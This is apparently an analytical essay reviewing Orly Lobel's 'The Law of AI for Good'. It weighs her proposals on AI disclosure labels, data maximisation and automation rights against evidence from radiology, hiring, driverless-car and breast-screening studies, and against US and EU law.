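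So far, robots have not displaced many carers. The journalist Murray reports in *Whatever happened to all those care robots* that care homes struggle to afford the machines and the training to use them, and that Pepper relies heavily on human help. Some research suggests that robots improve older people's well-being, but Murray found little evidence that they make carers' work easier. This undercuts one of the benefits Lobel claims. It also makes the loss Tamir and Kenneth fear look less imminent.

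Tamir and Kenneth see "real moments of complacency" in the book, and their other example is its treatment of Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and later argued that ethics departments inside technology companies end up serving the company. Lobel thinks society can steer private companies towards good ends. Tamir and Kenneth reply that harsh outside criticism may be what makes companies change, and the face-recognition firms that improved after Buolamwini's audit are a good example.

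Lobel answers that she takes the warning seriously and sees a role for activists inside and outside companies. But she argues that refusing to use helpful tools can be as dangerous as using imperfect ones, and that "critique is easier than the art and science of building something better". In her view, if too many ethical people stay away, a few others will go on shaping the technology.

Lobel's reply is a reasonable warning to anyone who wants to avoid the industry, but Tamir and Kenneth did not recommend avoiding it. They asked who should do care work. Lobel extends their question to teaching and describes it as a choice between incremental improvement and radical change, but she does not say which she would choose for a care home.

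### Too little trust and too much

Even a well-designed machine does little good if people ignore its advice or follow it blindly, and Lobel thinks people make both mistakes. The first is algorithm aversion, the distrust of an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. In one series of experiments she cites, a program was better than people's friends and relatives at predicting which jokes they would find funny, but people still distrusted it. They trusted it more after the researchers explained that it worked by asking thousands of people which jokes they liked. Lobel calls the opposite mistake "algorithmic adoration". In an experiment at Georgia Tech, people followed a robot along plainly wrong routes during what seemed to be a fire.

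Lawmakers in Europe and America want companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, often on the assumption that openness builds trust. In *Do We Need to Know What Is Artificial?*, Lobel (2024) argues that such labels may instead lead people to reject good advice, for example about a dose of insulin.

Her leading evidence is an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, reported in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was accurate in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed it came from an AI. Among the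 other doctors, the difference was not significant.

Lobel reports the radiologists' ratings but leaves out the diagnoses. The label made no significant difference to how often radiologists or the other doctors diagnosed correctly. Radiologists rated the AI's advice lower but relied on it about as much as on a colleague's. The experiment revealed a different danger, because doctors trusted bad advice whatever its source. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong.

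A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave doctors only correct advice. This time the label had no significant effect on the ratings. Doctors overall diagnosed more accurately when they thought the advice came from an AI, although the difference was not significant for radiologists or for the other doctors separately. That is the opposite of what Lobel fears. But because all the advice was right, greater accuracy may only mean greater deference, which would do harm whenever the AI was wrong.

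Job applicants were similarly willing to deal with a machine. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, most of those given the choice picked the AI interviewer.

Lobel's other evidence suggests ways to reduce aversion without hiding the use of AI. People used an algorithm more when they could adjust its forecasts slightly. They also trusted an automated adviser more if it had been there from the start than if it had replaced a person. Explanations are less dependable, since some studies found that people became worse at spotting an algorithm's errors when they could see more of how it worked. Even if trust is all that matters, disclosing the source is useful because a doctor who doesn't know which advice comes from the AI cannot learn from experience how often the AI is right.

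### What the law requires

American disclosure laws mostly cover chatbots that deal with consumers. In DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), the law firm set out the main state rules as of January 2026:

| State | When the law requires disclosure |
|---|---|
| Maine | In any trade with consumers, if the bot might mislead them into thinking it is human |
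| New Jersey | At the start of any conversation in which a bot sells or advertises goods or real estate |
| California | When someone intends a bot to pass as human in order to deceive people into a transaction |
| Colorado | When a high-risk system deals with a consumer about matters such as jobs, housing or health care, unless it is obviously AI |
| Utah | When a consumer asks; at the start, when regulated professionals use generative AI in high-risk dealings with clients |

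In Maine nobody has to prove that the bot misled a customer, but in California a plaintiff has to show what the company intended, which is often difficult. Federal law against deceptive trade also requires disclosure when customers do not expect a chatbot and knowing about it would probably affect their choices.

New York and California have separate disclosure rules for companion chatbots, and Utah has one for mental health chatbots. DLA Piper attributes these rules more to concern about other harms these conversations might cause than to concern about commercial deception.

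Lobel's argument about rejected advice is weak against most of these laws. A radiologist who distrusts a good diagnosis may harm a patient, but a shopper who becomes warier of a sales bot has probably lost nothing. A label on a companion app may be partly meant to make the user a little more detached. Her argument applies better to rules such as Quebec's, which requires organisations to tell people when they use automated tools to make decisions about them. A person who is told this might insist on a human decision that turns out worse.

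Lobel is also more favourable to labels on pictures and videos. A label on a fake video of a politician helps viewers judge whether the event happened, and she suggests rules for specific areas such as election advertising and news. She prefers to encourage artists to disclose their use of AI voluntarily.

### A right to know

Some people would want the label even if it made them trust good advice less. They may find it degrading to confide in a machine they take for a person, or feel that a human should make some decisions about their lives. Lobel puts dignity first in her list of seven reasons for disclosure, and notes that people can ask for a human only if they know they are dealing with a machine.

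In *The Law of AI for Good*, Lobel says she neither denies nor defends moral reasons of this kind. She asks the people who rely on them to say so openly, and to state how much inaccuracy, unfairness or ill health they would accept in return. This is a fair request. If a label leads some people with diabetes to ignore a better insulin dose, protecting the right to know harms their health, and they may not be the people who care most about that right.

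But the 2024 essay is less neutral. Lobel argues that there is no "broad principled need" to distinguish what people make from what AI makes, because the case for disclosure depends on its goals. Dignity then becomes one goal to weigh against others, which people who believe in a right to know would not accept. Suppose a helpline finds that callers follow sound advice more often when they assume the counsellor is human. Under Lobel's approach, this would be a reason for the helpline not to tell them it uses AI. Someone who believes in a right to know would answer that the helpline was deceiving its callers, however well the advice worked.

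## Should law require more data and more automation?

Most proposals to regulate AI rely on data minimisation and a human in the loop. Data minimisation is the privacy rule that an organisation may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. A human in the loop is a person who makes the final decision or takes part in it. In *The Law of AI for Good*, Lobel proposes a counterpart to each. Data maximisation would give people a right to be included in complete and connected datasets, and an automation right would let them demand that a machine make the decision where machines have proved better than people.

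### What missing data costs

A program makes poor predictions about groups that rarely appear in its training data. Roberts, in *The Health Equity Machine?*, cites an example from Lobel's book: software that looks for cancerous moles will be unreliable on dark skin if its developers trained it mostly on pale skin. Medical researchers long left women and minorities out of clinical trials, so gaps like this are common in health data. They also occur outside medicine. Some cities find potholes through an app on residents' phones, so districts where few people run the app may wait longer for repairs.

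Even a complete dataset can hide bias if it doesn't record which groups people belong to. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to a lender, which approves 700 of them. It may have approved 70% of each sex, or 80% of the men and 55% of the women. The total is the same either way, so nobody can tell which happened without a record of each applicant's sex. Gillis points out in *The Transparency Machine* that American law limits how far lenders may collect such information for loans other than mortgages.

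Researchers can sometimes recover the missing facts. The American database of medical-device failures has no field for a patient's sex, so computer scientists wrote a program that searched the reports for gendered pronouns. Roberts repeats Lobel's figure that 67% of 340,000 reports of injury or death involved women. This gives researchers a reason to investigate whether devices are more dangerous for women, though women may simply have more of them.

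More data does not correct every bias. Roberts also describes an algorithm that helped health-care providers decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. But patients who cannot afford care have lower costs, however ill they are, and one study found that such an algorithm missed over half of the Black patients who could have benefited. More records of the same kind would not have helped. Data on race helped researchers discover the problem, but fixing it required predicting something other than cost.

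### The ban-the-box experiment

Hiding information from decision-makers can make discrimination worse. Lobel cites research on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal convictions on application forms. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect there in 2015. The applicants were men in their early twenties applying for entry-level jobs, mostly in chain shops and restaurants. Agan and Starr sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a white name, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction.

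J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from a research network that studies poverty, gives the callback rates at companies that removed the question:

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 11.5% | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| After the law | 14.8% | 10.4% | 4.4 points |

In relative terms, the white advantage grew from 7%, which was not statistically significant, to 43%. Once employers could not see applicants' records, white men with convictions received many more callbacks and Black men with convictions received a few more, but Black men without convictions received substantially fewer. Agan and Starr conclude that employers used race to guess who had a record and that they exaggerated the real difference between the races. A high-school equivalency certificate predicts a record much more strongly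 than race does, but J-PAL reports that callbacks did not depend on whether an applicant had the certificate or an ordinary diploma.

It is less certain whether the laws also reduced Black men's employment. In *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, Doleac and Hansen estimated that the laws lowered employment among young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in the coding of the laws. It found a similar result in one national survey but no detectable effect in a much larger one.

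The experiment supports Lobel's claim that withholding data is not neutral, but it does not show that employers should have all of it. Companies that asked about convictions called back 13.4% of applicants without a record and 8.2% of those with one, so the question helped some Black men and hurt others. Regulators could also require employers to record applicants' race for an auditor but keep it from recruiters, which the experiment did not test. Lobel would go further. She thinks the best way to prevent discrimination may be to let an algorithm use data on race and gender. The experiment cannot show whether she is right, because human employers made every decision in it.

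### From limiting collection to policing misuse

Data maximisation would also require organisations to collect fuller information. Lobel would keep privacy rights but wants lawmakers to weigh them against health and equality, not only against cheaper services. She notes that privacy has often protected the powerful, including men who abused their families out of the state's sight. In her reply to the symposium on her book, Lobel calls for lawmakers to shift from restricting data collection at the outset to regulating misuse and harm. She also wants the law to require much wider access to data.

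Roberts and her co-author Peter Salib have a more specific plan for medicine. They would let a developer sell a product that is safe and reliable for the people its data represents, then give the developer a fixed period to collect data on everyone else. Sales would help pay for the data collection. Roberts points to Myriad Genetics, which in 2018 launched a genetic test that was accurate only for women of exclusively European ancestry. After a public outcry, the company gained access to data from the Cleveland Clinic that made the test accurate for other women. The plan would get a useful product to some patients early, but the patients who wait would be the ones medicine has already neglected. It would also need a stiff penalty for developers that miss the deadline.

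A right to inclusion may not fill the gaps in the data if people stay away. In *Cycles and Loops*, Bugga and Price describe an "exclusion cycle" in medicine. A doctor treats minority patients worse, some of them withdraw or argue, and the doctor takes this as evidence that such patients are difficult. An AI that gives minority patients poor results can start a similar cycle, because those patients may then avoid care and be missing from the records used to train the next version.

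### Who else can use the data

People may also have good reasons to stay out of a dataset. Allen (2022), in *Dismantling the "Black Opticon"*, argues that Black Americans face three dangers online: discriminatory oversurveillance, exclusion and predation. In *Racial Equity and Data Privacy*, an episode of the podcast Race and Regulation, Allen's example of surveillance is Geofeedia, whose tools helped police track protesters in Baltimore. Allen and Lobel both reject laws that ignore race, but they mean different things by exclusion. Lobel worries about people who are missing from the data, while Allen worries about companies that use data to shut Black people out of opportunities. A fuller dataset could make it easier for companies to do this.

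Policing misuse offers little protection when the harmful use is legal. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and many states then banned it. In her book, as Roberts notes, Lobel welcomes technology that gives women information about menstruation and fertility. Where abortion is a crime, prosecutors can seek those records, along with messages and location data. In Nebraska in 2022, Meta complied with a warrant for messages between a mother and her teenage daughter about abortion pills, and prosecutors charged the mother over the abortion. A rule against misuse would not have stopped them, because they were enforcing the law. Data minimisation gives more protection in such cases because it leaves companies with fewer records to hand over.

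Lobel's answer depends on political trust. She imagines that in a society with enough democratic trust, surveillance cameras could resemble "a kindly and watchful uncle or aunt", a phrase she borrows from an earlier writer. She leaves the line between privacy and transparency, among other choices, to democratic debate, which doesn't help a woman whose records outlast the law under which she shared them. She also mentions synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones, as a way to ease the conflict.

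These objections would be weaker against a narrower version of her proposal. The law could require data collection for a specified medical or equality purpose, separate the data from people's names where possible, and bar police from using it. But that would be closer to data minimisation than to its opposite.

### How an automation right would work

In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) defines automation rights as a right to demand AI that outperforms people and a duty to deploy it. Sometimes the law would also forbid people to intervene. She does not specify who could bring a claim, but her examples suggest passengers, patients, workers and people who deal with government agencies.

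Lobel wants empirical proof and lists six points on which to compare machines with people: performance, access, opacity, ease of tracing failures, capacity to improve, and liability. She does not say how to combine them. A program might diagnose better than a doctor but leave an injured patient with nobody to sue, and a regulator would have to decide whether performance or liability matters more.

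Lobel suggests that the agencies responsible for aviation and medicines could require automation by rule once it proved safer for travellers or patients. But the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before making a rule that transforms part of the economy. Lobel fears that judges would strike down large automation mandates on this ground.

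Negligence law could have the same effect without a new rule. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour could argue that a careful hospital would have used a program that finds more tumours. If courts agreed, other hospitals would adopt the program to avoid lawsuits. A US federal appeals court reasoned similarly in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when it held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. Medical claims are harder to win on this basis because courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors do.

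Lobel says that no laws mandate automation, but one of her examples comes close. Aviation rules let airliners fly as little as 1,000 feet above one another if they have accurate instruments and use autopilot, though pilots remain on board and are trained for the task. A less encouraging precedent is that some states require doctors and pharmacists to consult databases and screening tools that identify patients who may be misusing prescription drugs. Lobel cites this as part of the modern standard of care, but she also cites a critic who warns that the risk scores may be too high for marginalised patients.

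Her case is stronger where an agency decides how to use its own staff. The American workplace-safety agency can inspect only a small share of workplaces. Researchers whom Lobel cites estimated that it could have prevented more than twice as many injuries if it had used machine learning to choose which workplaces to inspect. This use is easier to defend because the agency can count injuries and people still carry out the inspections.

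### Driverless cars and breast screening

Driverless cars are Lobel's main example of a technology that law should eventually require. She cites the American road-safety agency for the claim that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. In its paper, the agency attributed the last failure in the chain of events before these crashes to drivers, and warned readers not to treat this as the cause. The figure also cannot show how many of those crashes driverless cars would avoid, or what new ones they would cause.

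Better evidence now comes from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, and the taxis drove only in areas the company had chosen.

By Lobel's comparative test, this evidence strongly supports allowing Waymo's cars in those cities. It also gives some support to her view that Governor Gavin Newsom was right to veto bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human operator in California's self-driving trucks, although the evidence comes from taxis. A duty to automate would need more evidence, covering every maker's vehicles as well as snow and country roads. It would also have to provide for people who cannot afford a new car.

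The Swedish trial MASAI offers unusually good evidence from medicine. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and reduced readings by 44%. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

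MASAI supports a duty to use AI much better than it supports a ban on human involvement. A radiologist saw every scan, so the trial doesn't show how the AI would have done alone. Some of Lobel's other evidence has the same limit. One child welfare study she cites found that software improved the work of caseworkers, who still made the decisions.

### What the person in the loop is for

Lobel's case for sometimes excluding people from automated decisions draws on *Humans in the Loop* by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the pair will have the strengths of both. In practice, people often approve whatever the machine recommends, lose skills they no longer use, or override the machine in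 biased ways. They also have to supervise a system that is supposed to do the job better than they can.

But Crootof and colleagues do not conclude that people should be removed from automated systems. They want lawmakers to decide what role the person should serve, then regulate the training, displays and staffing that role requires. Correcting errors is one of nine roles they list. A person may also take over when a system fails, explain a decision to someone it affects, or slow a process that could quickly do damage. Comparing average accuracy would not capture most of these roles.

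Aviation, which Lobel presents as a model, also shows how hard it is to certify that a machine is superior. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing first blamed the pilots, but investigators found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system. They also learned that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left pilots without adequate training materials. An agency that ordered airlines or hospitals to automate would likewise depend on the machines' makers for much of its information.

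As in hiring, a good average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose a program raises diagnostic accuracy from 85% to 95% for the 90% of patients in group A, but lowers it from 85% to 75% for the 10% in group B. Overall accuracy rises to 93%, so a duty to use the system with the higher overall accuracy would make diagnosis less accurate for group B. A regulator can detect this only with data on group membership, so a fair right to automation would depend on some of the data collection Lobel wants.

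Certifying a medical AI once would not be enough either. Bugga and Price explain that it can start out less biased than doctors and become more biased as it learns from their decisions. They also recognise that biased doctors with the final say may override an AI that has detected their mistakes. Regulators would have to keep testing both the program and the people who use it.

When an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the blame. In 2017 the American destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. A confusing touchscreen had let the crew transfer steering control without realising it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same system. Crootof and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and its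 makers. A law that forbade people to intervene would make it harder to blame them, but it would have to specify who is responsible instead. Lobel lists liability among her six comparisons without proposing a rule.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to have a person decide and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. This would give people a claim against a bad machine, and it could exist alongside Lobel's automation right, which gives them a claim to a good one.

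Public trust in automated decisions may depend more on where the data comes from than on how much AI is involved. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people thought a decision less legitimate the more AI contributed to it, but it mattered far more whether the data was collected for that decision or aggregated by a third party. If public trust works the same way, the connected datasets Lobel wants could reduce some of the trust she hopes to build in automated decisions.

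### Current law in Europe and America

Lobel complains that lawmakers focus on the risks of AI and neglect its benefits. None of the main laws gives people a general right to have a machine make a decision. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, lets people refuse many important decisions that a machine makes alone, but gives them no matching right to refuse a human decision.

Lobel's account of the EU's AI Act is less fair. She says the Act does not specify which risks are unacceptable, shortly after listing practices it bans, such as social scoring. She also objects to its rule on human oversight, but the passage she quotes requires only that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, not that they make each decision.

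The final Act also contains some of what she asks for. Article 10 lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as data on ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending that permission to other systems. The Act also requires member states to set up sandboxes, where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Gillis criticised the 2021 draft for not defining algorithmic discrimination and for treating humans in the loop as a "would-be panacea". The final text still doesn't define the term, but it requires providers to help human overseers avoid relying too much on the system.

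Colorado's AI law, as the legislature passed it in 2024, defined algorithmic discrimination to exclude systems that companies use only to test for bias or to widen a pool of applicants, so its drafters had considered beneficial uses too.

Lobel's charge fits the Biden administration better than the Trump administration. Biden's 2023 executive order dealt mainly with risks, as Lobel says, although it also called for investment in research. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and made it federal policy to remove barriers to AI. That April, the White House budget office told agencies to speed up their use of AI while keeping human oversight of high-impact uses. The same month, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The federal government now gives companies more encouragement to adopt AI and less reason to check whether it treats people equally.
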